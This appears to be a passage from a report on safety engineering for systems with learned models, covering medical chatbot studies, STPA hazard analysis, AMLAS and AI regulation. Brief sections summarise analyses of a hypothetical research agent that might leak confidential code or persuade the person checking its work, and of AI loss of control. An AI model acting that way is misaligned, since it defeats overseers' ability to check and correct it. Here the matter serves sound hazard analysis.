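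Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a condition.

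GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7 percent of cases when it read the scenario itself, but in only 65.7 percent of its conversations with participants. One reason was missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out details needed for the diagnosis, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those.

Participants also left relevant conditions out of their final answers after the model had mentioned them. Fewer than 34.5 percent of final answers contained a relevant condition, so at most about half of the conversations in which GPT-4o had mentioned one ended with a correct answer. Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant,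 which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate this loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, which favours longer lists, and participants named fewer conditions than the models suggested. The scores for choice of action do not have this problem, and the gap there was much smaller.

Some participants trusted the models for poor reasons. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

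Two common ways to test a model without people failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which participants scored below 20 percent. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients found a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

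The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and someone in pain might describe them more fully or panic and describe them less well. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people can look up easily. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests. But a perfect score would have raised GPT-4o's 94.7 percent by only about 5 points, whereas missing information and misunderstanding lowered it by 29 points before participants chose an answer. A newer model could reduce that loss by asking better questions, a different skill from answering exam questions.

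### When a person improves on a model

A single trial may be an exception. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scores, they converted each difference to Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

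People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

In two tasks from one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People alone recognised fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time, and with the AI's help they reached 69 percent. They would have done better to accept its answer every time. People alone classified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, and with the AI's help they reached 90 percent, better than either alone.

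A simple formula shows what the person has to do. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, r the probability that the person keeps a right answer, and s the probability that the person corrects a wrong one. The combination is then right in a share of cases equal to

a·r + (1 − a)·s,

which is better than the AI alone only if (1 − a)·s is greater than a·(1 − r). Over-trust means a low s, and ignoring good advice means a low r.

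Suppose the person corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the person can wrongly overrule up to 18 percent of its correct answers before the combination does worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the limit is below 3 percent. So when the AI is more accurate, the person must wrongly overrule a smaller share of its correct answers to avoid making the results worse, even if they spot errors as well as before. This is close to Bainbridge's point about monitoring a better decision maker, but the task is not always impossible. In the bird experiment, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors.

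Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference on average when the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence, though either might be expected to help people judge its advice. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person received the AI's answer and made the final decision. They suggest dividing the work instead, so that the AI does only the parts it clearly does better than people, but only three of the experiments had tried this.

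The results varied greatly between experiments, most of which predate the wide use of chatbots. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, so they don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor whenever the AI scores higher. A doctor who makes the AI's answer worse in several easy cases but catches one fatal dose lowers the average while making the system safer. To find out whether doctors do this, researchers would have to count dangerous errors separately.

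### Whether skills fade

Bainbridge's claim that automation erodes skill has had its most direct medical test in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor withdraws the camera. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials have consistently found that this software helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Many of the additional growths are tiny, so finding them may not prevent deaths, and long-term studies have not yet shown whether it does.

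In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced the software. They looked only at examinations performed without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before their centres introduced the software and 22.4 percent afterwards. This is what Bainbridge would predict, but the study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain some of the fall.

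A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After |
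|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. That would be almost as large as the fall in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

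Training with the software may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had learned with it performed better examinations afterwards, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Overall, the evidence for skill loss over months is mixed. Bainbridge was more worried about the longer term, because she thought the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Before-and-after studies of doctors who learned without the software cannot test this concern.

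### Two trials in working clinics

Deployment has worked best in trials where designers changed how people worked instead of just giving them a model to consult. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The software rated the risk of each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest ratings, and one read the rest.

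Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure. Radiologists performed 44 percent fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was about the same. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group, which makes it less likely that the reduction in readings led to more missed tumours. The trial shows that the new procedure as a whole worked at least as well as the old one, but it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group was screened by software alone.

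Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant based on GPT-4o during about 40,000 patient visits in 2025. The assistant read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Only a red signal required the clinician to look at the assistant's comments. This limited interruptions, and so reduced the risk that clinicians would start to ignore them. Penda also had colleagues coach the clinicians in using the assistant.

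Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. Unlike the chatbots in the British study, the assistant did not depend on a layperson to choose the relevant symptoms or decide when to ask for advice. It still depended on the notes, so it could not use a symptom that the clinician never asked about or did not write down.

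## Analysing an AI system as a set of control loops

The Swedish and Kenyan trials tested whole procedures, but only once the procedures were in use with patients. Hazard analysis has to come earlier. A fault tree is hard to apply when every part works as specified but a clinician trusts a signal too much. In the early 2000s Leveson proposed a theory of accidents that covers such cases, and she later helped develop a hazard analysis method based on it. Other researchers have since applied both the theory and the method to systems that contain learned models.

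### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson named the theory STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It starts from constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, enforces a constraint by sending *commands* to the process it controls, and receives *feedback* about the result. To choose a command, the controller needs a picture of the process, such as where the aircraft are and how fast they are moving. Leveson calls this the *process model*, which is unrelated to models in machine learning. According to STAMP, accidents occur when these loops do not keep the system within its constraints. A broken part can cause this, but so can a late command, missing feedback or an incorrect process model.

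The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the system allowed them to deploy only when switches on the wheels registered the aircraft's weight. This touchdown, in a crosswind, was so soft that the switches did not register it, and the aircraft's controls stayed set for flight. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and, with little runway left, increased engine power to stop sooner. The extra power pushed the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

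A less serious case comes from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals. The same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a halt, its nose dips slightly, but the simulator did not reproduce this. Without that feedback, the pilots braked harder and for longer. Adding the missing movement to the software was a better solution than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

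STAMP counts design features, procedures, laws and even insurance as forms of control. Under a definition this broad, every accident involves inadequate control, so no accident could refute the theory. Leveson and Thomas themselves describe it as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur. Its value depends on whether it helps analysts find hazards they would otherwise miss.

### The four steps of STPA

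The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard round into a constraint. "Aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance". Hazards describe the whole system and name no part of it, because an analyst who writes "brake failure" at this point may overlook other reasons why an aircraft does not stop.
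2. Draw the control structure, with each controller above whatever it controls. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. An arrow means only that someone can send a command, not that anyone will obey it.
3. Look for situations in which each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, and how a safe command might fail to have its effect.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

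- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is harmful, or gives the wrong amount.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

An analyst has to state the situation in which a command is unsafe, because hardly any command is always unsafe. Braking is correct after landing but dangerous during take-off. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters while the craft is still in the air, a command that would be correct a moment after touchdown.

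Leveson and Thomas state that the four categories are provably complete. This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong only in content, timing or duration. But complete categories do not guarantee a complete list of dangers, because somebody still has to think of each hazardous condition, such as a crosswind.

STPA is also a worst-case method. In the third step, the analyst ignores how likely an unsafe command is and whether a safeguard would catch it. For example, the analyst includes a failure of the main brake even if there is a backup, because designers want the main brake to work anyway and the backup may not be good enough.

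### Outlining organs for radiotherapy

Suppose a hospital uses a learned model to prepare radiotherapy. The example and its figures are invented. A patient has a CT scan, which consists of many cross-sections, or slices, of the body. A doctor outlines the tumour and prescribes a dose, and the model outlines the healthy organs nearby. A planner reviews the model's outlines and sets a dose limit for each organ. Planning software then searches for beams that treat the tumour within those limits, and a physicist checks the plan. Over the next few weeks, the treatment machine delivers the dose in daily portions.

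The losses are that radiation injures the patient and that the cancer survives because the treatment was too weak. Two hazards lead to them:

- H1: a healthy organ receives more radiation than its limit.
- H2: part of the tumour receives less than the prescribed dose.

The corresponding constraints are that every organ must stay within its limit and that the whole tumour must receive the prescribed dose. The second step gives a diagram like this:

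```
Physicist
   ↓ approve or reject the plan      ↑ plan, outlines, calculated doses
Planner
   ↓ correct outlines, set limits    ↑ outlines, calculated doses
Outlining model and planning software
   ↓ beam settings                   ↑ record of doses delivered
Treatment machine
   ↓ beam on, beam off               ↑ images of the patient's position
Patient
```

The outlines go up to the planner as feedback, but they also determine where the planning software applies the dose limits. If the planner accepts an outline without checking it, the outline acts as a command. Leveson and Thomas consider it mostly harmless to confuse feedback with commands in the diagram, because an analyst who treats the outline as feedback will find the same problem in the fourth step.

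The table lists some of the unsafe commands from the third step, with a constraint to prevent each one. The last column relates to testing. Developers of such models commonly report an overlap score, which compares the model's outline with one drawn by an expert.

| Kind | Unsafe command | Constraint | Does the overlap score show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model gives no outline for an organ near the tumour, so no limit applies there (H1) | The software must not calculate a plan until every organ on a checklist has an outline or a recorded reason for having none | Only if testers count a missing outline as zero |
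| Harmful | The model's outline stops short at the end of the organ nearest the tumour (H1) | The planner must check each slice near the tumour | Barely |
| Harmful | The model's outline of an organ spills into the tumour, so the software spares part of the tumour (H2) | The software must flag any organ outline that overlaps the tumour | Barely |
| Harmful | The physicist approves a plan with outlines that nobody has checked (H1, H2) | The software must block approval until a named person has confirmed each outline | No |
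| Too late | The machine delivers a plan based on a scan from before the patient lost weight (H1, H2) | Staff must make a new plan when the daily images differ from the scan by more than a set amount | No |
| Too long | The machine keeps the beam on after the patient has moved (H1, H2) | The machine must stop the beam when the patient moves more than a set distance | No |

The usual overlap score is

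2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the volume inside the model's outline, B is the volume inside the expert's, and A ∩ B is the volume they share. The score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not touch. Suppose an organ fills 100 slices of equal area and the model leaves out the last two, which lie nearest the tumour. The score is 2 × 98 / (98 + 100), or 0.99. A second outline covers the whole organ but adds 10 percent to its volume on the side away from the tumour. It scores 2 × 100 / (110 + 100), or 0.95, and does no harm. The first outline has the better score, but if the slices are 3 millimetres thick, it leaves 6 millimetres of the organ without a dose limit, right where the radiation is strongest.

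Developers could fix this part of the problem with a better test, either by measuring the largest gap between the two outlines or by making a plan from the model's outline and calculating the dose to the organ as the expert outlined it. A model whose outlines were always right would remove the first four rows, although nobody could know they were right without checking. The last two rows would remain. The outline in the fifth row may match the scan perfectly and still be wrong for a patient who has lost five kilograms since the scan.

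The fourth step is to work out why a controller might act unsafely. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an STPA of robot-assisted breast imaging, lists three things to check when the controller is a person: the feedback they receive, their beliefs about how the system behaves, and the instructions they get from outside. All three could explain why a physicist approves unchecked outlines. The screen may show corrected and uncorrected outlines in the same colour. The physicist and the planner may each believe that the other checks them. The hospital's procedure may require a review of the outlines without specifying who should do it. Requiring a signature for each outline would address most of these problems, while telling both people to be more careful would not address any.

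A safe command can also fail to take effect. For example, a planner may correct an outline after the software has calculated the doses, so the machine delivers a plan based on the old outline. The software could prevent this by cancelling a plan whenever anyone edits an outline it uses.

Studies of real clinics also find hazards that do not come from the outlines. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a task group of American medical physicists, which found that errors in radiotherapy came more often from workflow than from equipment or software. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) collected 579 high-risk problems from earlier studies. Half concerned treatment delivery, and a quarter outlining and planning.

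Their review also found that the recommended remedies tended to add to the department's workload. Three of the constraints in the table give staff extra work, and a planner with 30 outlines to confirm may start to confirm them without looking. An analyst should therefore run the new checks through the third step as well. Constraints that the software enforces automatically, like the one on overlap with the tumour, need less attention from staff as long as false alarms are rare.

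### What the theory has shown about AI systems

Dobbe sets out four conditions for adequate control. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the system influenced decisions using illegitimate inputs, did not account for how a false accusation affects a family, and had no safeguards. He argues that a model of the process that included the families would have led to constraints such as a proper way to contest an accusation.

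Measuring the accuracy of the fraud predictions would have revealed little of this. But Dobbe was working backwards from a known disaster, and in hindsight it is easy to see which of the four conditions was missing. The case does not show that an analyst would have found the problem beforehand, or that officials would have listened.

Dobbe also uses the theory to divide responsibility. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The NTSB found that the car's design allowed the driver to stay disengaged for long periods and that its system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path. Dobbe turns these findings into constraints on the manufacturer, which must prevent prolonged disengagement and either make the system detect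 crossing trucks or limit it to places where missing one cannot cause an accident.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three systems: a linear model that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and a group of text-to-image programs that artists use for storyboards. STPA's third step needed little change. Its first step needed more, because the losses included matters such as privacy and creativity, which people disagree about more than they do about plane crashes.

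Their most useful finding for safety is that the rules for using a model can change the roles in the diagram. If a hospital requires physicians to follow a sepsis alert, the alert in effect controls them, even though it looks like advice. The physicians then no longer provide an independent check, although the people and the model are the same. The researchers also identified a cause of accidents that traditional STPA does not usually consider, which is that safeguards do not keep up when developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it. Another common cause was missing feedback between the people who had collected a dataset and those who later trained a model on it.

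Rismani and colleagues had good access to the developers. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The study shows that STPA can be applied to very different AI systems, but not how many hazards the analyses missed.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks published by the companies that build the most capable models. He found no systematic method for identifying hazards, only workshops, expert forecasts and internal discussions. He analysed a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside such a company and might leak confidential code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) for this situation.

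The analysis added causes that the sketch had not made explicit. Staff might delay a shutdown because of a deadline, or lack the authority to insist on it. A command to reset the agent's memory might work only partly, with no feedback to show that the reset was incomplete. The agent might persuade the person who checks its work. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find these causes, and the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The comparison therefore shows that a systematic search can add to an unsystematic one, which is useful but unsurprising. Mylius recommends that a company try the method on a real system.

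*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) deals with the fear that people will lose control of AI. Writers use "loss of control" to mean different things, from a powerful system's sudden escape to society's slowly growing dependence on AI. Under STAMP, control is lost whenever a system violates its safety constraints. For each part of a simple control loop, including the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, its sensors and its delays, the researchers wrote prompts to help engineers find ways AI could cause that part to go wrong. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

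This approach helps engineers look for ordinary causes of lost control, such as a delayed signal, before exotic ones. But the definition is so broad that it also covers the Tupolev in Moscow. Many people who worry about losing control of AI are thinking more narrowly of a system that resists correction, and analysing one simple loop reveals little about that. Barrett and colleagues say that they leave out alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its designers intend, and that they have not fully dealt with groups of agents or systems that change their own training. They call it an open question whether the framework could apply to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general.

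### Dependence on the analyst

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), which tried STPA with ChatGPT, notes that the third step depends heavily on the analyst's expertise and that many people find the method hard to carry out. Data in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review are consistent with this. A 2019 analysis of the Halcyon, a radiotherapy machine, listed 144 unsafe commands and 385 scenarios that could cause them, while a 2022 analysis of the same machine listed 110 and 254. The difference does not prove that either team overlooked something, because the analysts may have drawn the system's boundaries differently or described it in more or less detail. But a hospital that commissioned only one analysis would not know what the other might have added.

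Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds with a more formal way to write the scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. Mylius adds that each scenario can be traced back to a command, a hazard and a loss, so others can check the reasoning. These are good answers to the complaint that STPA is subjective, because a written diagram is easier to challenge than the conclusions of a workshop. They help less with dangers that neither the analyst nor the reviewer has thought of. Mylius also suggests that language models could do some of the work, since STPA divides it into small tasks. This might produce longer lists, but someone would still have to judge which entries were right.

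### The missing probabilities

STPA does not calculate how likely each scenario is. An analyst can rank scenarios by the severity of the resulting losses, but in radiotherapy nearly all of them lead to an injured patient or a surviving tumour. A department with hundreds of scenarios and two physicists needs another way to decide which to address first.

Most radiotherapy departments that have published a hazard analysis use an older method that does provide numbers. Of the 62 studies in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review, 75 percent used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and 10 percent used STPA. In FMEA, a team lists how each step of a procedure could go wrong, scores each problem for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. On ten-point scales, a fault that escapes notice scores 100 whether it is constant and harmless (10 × 1 × 10) or rare and lethal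 (1 × 10 × 10). Several teams therefore treated every problem above a certain severity as high-risk, whatever its total. Teams also disagreed about what counts as a high total, with one setting the threshold at 80 and another at 199 on the same scoring system.

Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best guide when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25 supports his argument, because it gave people confidence without evidence. But data are worth using where they exist. A hospital can count how often planners correct the model's outlines and start with the organs they correct most. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for a Finnish research centre, offers optional extensions to the method and discusses multiplied scores like those used in FMEA. Such additions can help a team choose its priorities, but evidence that a system's accident rate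 is low enough has to come from outside STPA.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software or situations in which nothing had failed, and that it cost much less. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good kind of test because the analysts cannot work backwards from the answer. But the claims come from the method's developers, who support them by citing presentations at workshops on STAMP and STPA.

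Hindmarsh and colleagues' review includes a 2016 study that applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery, which delivers a high dose of radiation to a small target. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe commands and 472 scenarios. These counts don't show which method prevents more harm, since one failure mode may correspond to several scenarios, and a long list may contain mostly trivial problems. To find out, researchers would have to assign the methods to separate, equally skilled teams and later check which real accidents each list had included.

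A trial at Google came somewhat closer to this. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, all failures of online services. John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote the report on the trial. The trial suggests that the method takes a manageable amount of staff time. No second team used another method, so we can't tell from the trial whether STPA was better than the alternatives.

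### Controllers whose picture nobody can read

Analysts using STPA ask how a controller represents the process it controls and how that representation could be wrong. In an aircraft's automatic brake, an engineer can find the variable that records whether the aircraft has landed, then list the sensor faults that would make it wrong. A learned model may have no such variable. The developers Rismani and colleagues consulted said they had limited insight into, and control over, what their models had learned. *RL-STPA* (2026) acknowledges that analysts have to reinterpret STPA's steps when the controller is a trained network.

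One response is to analyse the model's development. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. Only two covered development as well as operation, and none examined the inside of the model. The review proposes adding control loops for data collection and training, and treating the layers of a network as separate parts. The added loops seem clearly worthwhile. If the outlining model fails on patients with metal hips because the training scans included no such patients, a loop between the clinic and the developers would help someone discover this. Dividing the model into layers may show where an error arises, but an engineer who knows this may still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next patient.

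Another response is that analysts cannot observe people's reasoning either, yet STPA has always included pilots and operators. Analysts ask what the person could see, what the procedures said and what would happen if the person was mistaken. The comparison is only partly valid. Analysts can also guess which mistakes a pilot might make, because they know what it is like to be tired or to misread a dial, and they can interview pilots. They have much less basis for guessing which scans will confuse a model.

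STPA is a worst-case method, so it does not always need such guesses. An analyst can assume that any outline may be wrong, for whatever reason, and ask how the planner or the software would catch it. That works for outlines because a planner can compare them with the scan. It works less well when nobody can judge an output before acting on it, or when the output may persuade the person checking it, as Mylius feared with the research agent. Safety then depends much more on the model's own behaviour, which is why some researchers argue that general-purpose models can be dangerous in themselves.

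## Standards and safety cases for systems that contain learned models

An STPA produces a list of constraints, such as the rule that radiotherapy software must flag any organ outline that overlaps the tumour. Somebody then has to show that the finished system obeys them. In many industries the developer does this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If the system contains a learned model, the developer has to connect something engineers can measure, such as the share of pedestrians the model detects, to a hazard, such as a car that does not stop at a crossing.

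### From a crossing to a rectangle of pixels

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for making this connection, called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written part of the safety case. One of its examples is a driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

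In the first stage, engineers use a hazard analysis of the whole car to decide how much of the job of preventing the hazard belongs to the model. In the example, the model must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. That distance is plausible for a town, since a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 46 metres to stop if it takes one second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s². Engineers can assign less of the job to the model if a radar also detects pedestrians or a person is ready to take over, though they have to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

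The second stage defines "correct position" in terms of the model's output, because nobody can test a model for it otherwise. A detector marks each person in the image with a rectangle. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that no rectangle should be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person. They add that the model should place a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position, detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and do so in all the lighting the car will encounter and whatever a person's pose.

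Whether 5 pixels is a safe tolerance depends on the rest of the car. For example, a camera might be mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road and produce an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees. At 50 metres, an error of 5 pixels sideways shifts a pedestrian's estimated position by only 15 centimetres. But if the software estimates distance from the point where the feet touch the road, an error of 5 pixels up or down shifts that position about 5 metres nearer or farther. The software could then place someone who is on the crossing well beyond it.

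A useless model can also meet some of these requirements. For example, a model that draws no rectangles will not draw any that are too large. If few of the test images contain a person, it can also exceed the required accuracy, like the program that labelled every scan "not urgent". Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, and they ask engineers to validate the requirements before building on them. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector meets them. The simulation is most informative if the detector only just meets them.

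### Data, tests and deployment

In the third stage, engineers turn the requirements on the model into requirements on its data. Hawkins and colleagues name four properties to specify. The examples below are based on theirs, except the last, which is invented.

| Property | Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Cameras sit where they will sit on the car | Training on aerial views |
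| Completeness | Images cover sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting | A detector that works only by day |
| Accuracy | Labels mark the part of each pedestrian closest to the roadway | Labellers marking different points |
| Balance | Enough images show children and wheelchair users | A good average that hides poor detection of children |

Labels affect a model's measured performance as well as its training. In one study of eye images, the same model made 30 percent fewer errors when specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of by majority vote.

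The engineers divide the data into three sets. In the fourth stage, developers train the model on one set, check it on another, and record why they chose that type of model and its settings. In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers use the third set to verify that the model meets each safety requirement.

The verifiers have to consider how errors combine. Suppose the detector misses a person in 7 percent of images, and the car brakes too late only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens to about one pedestrian in 600,000. If they always affect the same people, perhaps those whose dark clothes blend into the road, it happens to seven in 100. The error rate on single images is the same in both cases, so the verifiers need to test sequences of images.

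In the sixth stage, engineers install the model in the car and test the two together. A detector that passes every test on a fast computer may be too slow on the car's own hardware. A bad result at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one, sometimes as far as the requirements.

The argument explicitly assumes that the original hazard analysis assigned the right requirements to the model. The safety case for the whole car must justify that assumption. In Tempe, a detector that satisfied every AMLAS requirement would still have worked alongside software that withheld emergency braking for one second. AMLAS therefore links a test score to a hazard, but it cannot reveal a hazard that the analysts missed.

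AMLAS also takes a lot of work to apply. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to the detector in a pedestrian emergency braking system, a demonstration system that ran only in a simulator. The process requires 34 separate pieces of evidence for that one component.

### Standards for cars that work as designed

Carmakers had long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. ISO 21448, published in its full form in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation, or when people misuse the car in foreseeable ways. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally concentrated on failures and implicitly assumed that a system working as intended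 was safe. Leveson had rejected that assumption more than 30 years before carmakers had a standard for the problem.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun shining into a camera. They then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also test for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed. They are trying to prevent accidents like the Tempe crash, in which the car reported no fault.

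Statisticians can partly estimate how many hazardous scenarios remain unknown. If a fleet records 1,000 hazardous scenes, and 40 of them are the only example of their type, about 4 percent of future hazardous scenes will be of types not yet recorded. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised. It assumes that future roads will resemble the recorded ones, and it does not measure how severe the unseen scenes will be.

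UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise accident, led the drafting, and the third edition appeared in March 2023. The standard lists subjects that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no road test. Developers must also define measurements that show whether their claims still hold once the product is in use. If a company claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses, every illegal pass in Austin counts against the claim, even though no child was hurt. The company can learn that its argument is wrong before there are enough accidents to calculate a rate.

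ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Much of ISO/PAS 8800 overlaps with AMLAS, including requirements on the model, data management and a written safety argument, but it also covers monitoring after the car is on the road.

### Systems and models in European law

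The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The duties for a system depend mainly on its purpose. A language model inside a program that ranks emergency patients is part of a high-risk system, but the same model inside a recipe app is not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage foreseeable risks, make human oversight possible, and declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. Cars are largely exempt from these provisions because separate laws on vehicle approval cover them.

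The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the model for. Developers must give technical information to companies that build systems on their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, their duties also include testing the model against deliberate attacks, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one set of procedures to these models and to those covered by a US law on frontier AI. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used only inside the company that might circumvent oversight.

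The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying that same day, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as ranking emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the developer of a language model has duties under the Act that the maker of a triage program built on it does not, although other laws on medical products may already apply to the program.

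### What a frontier safety case has to claim

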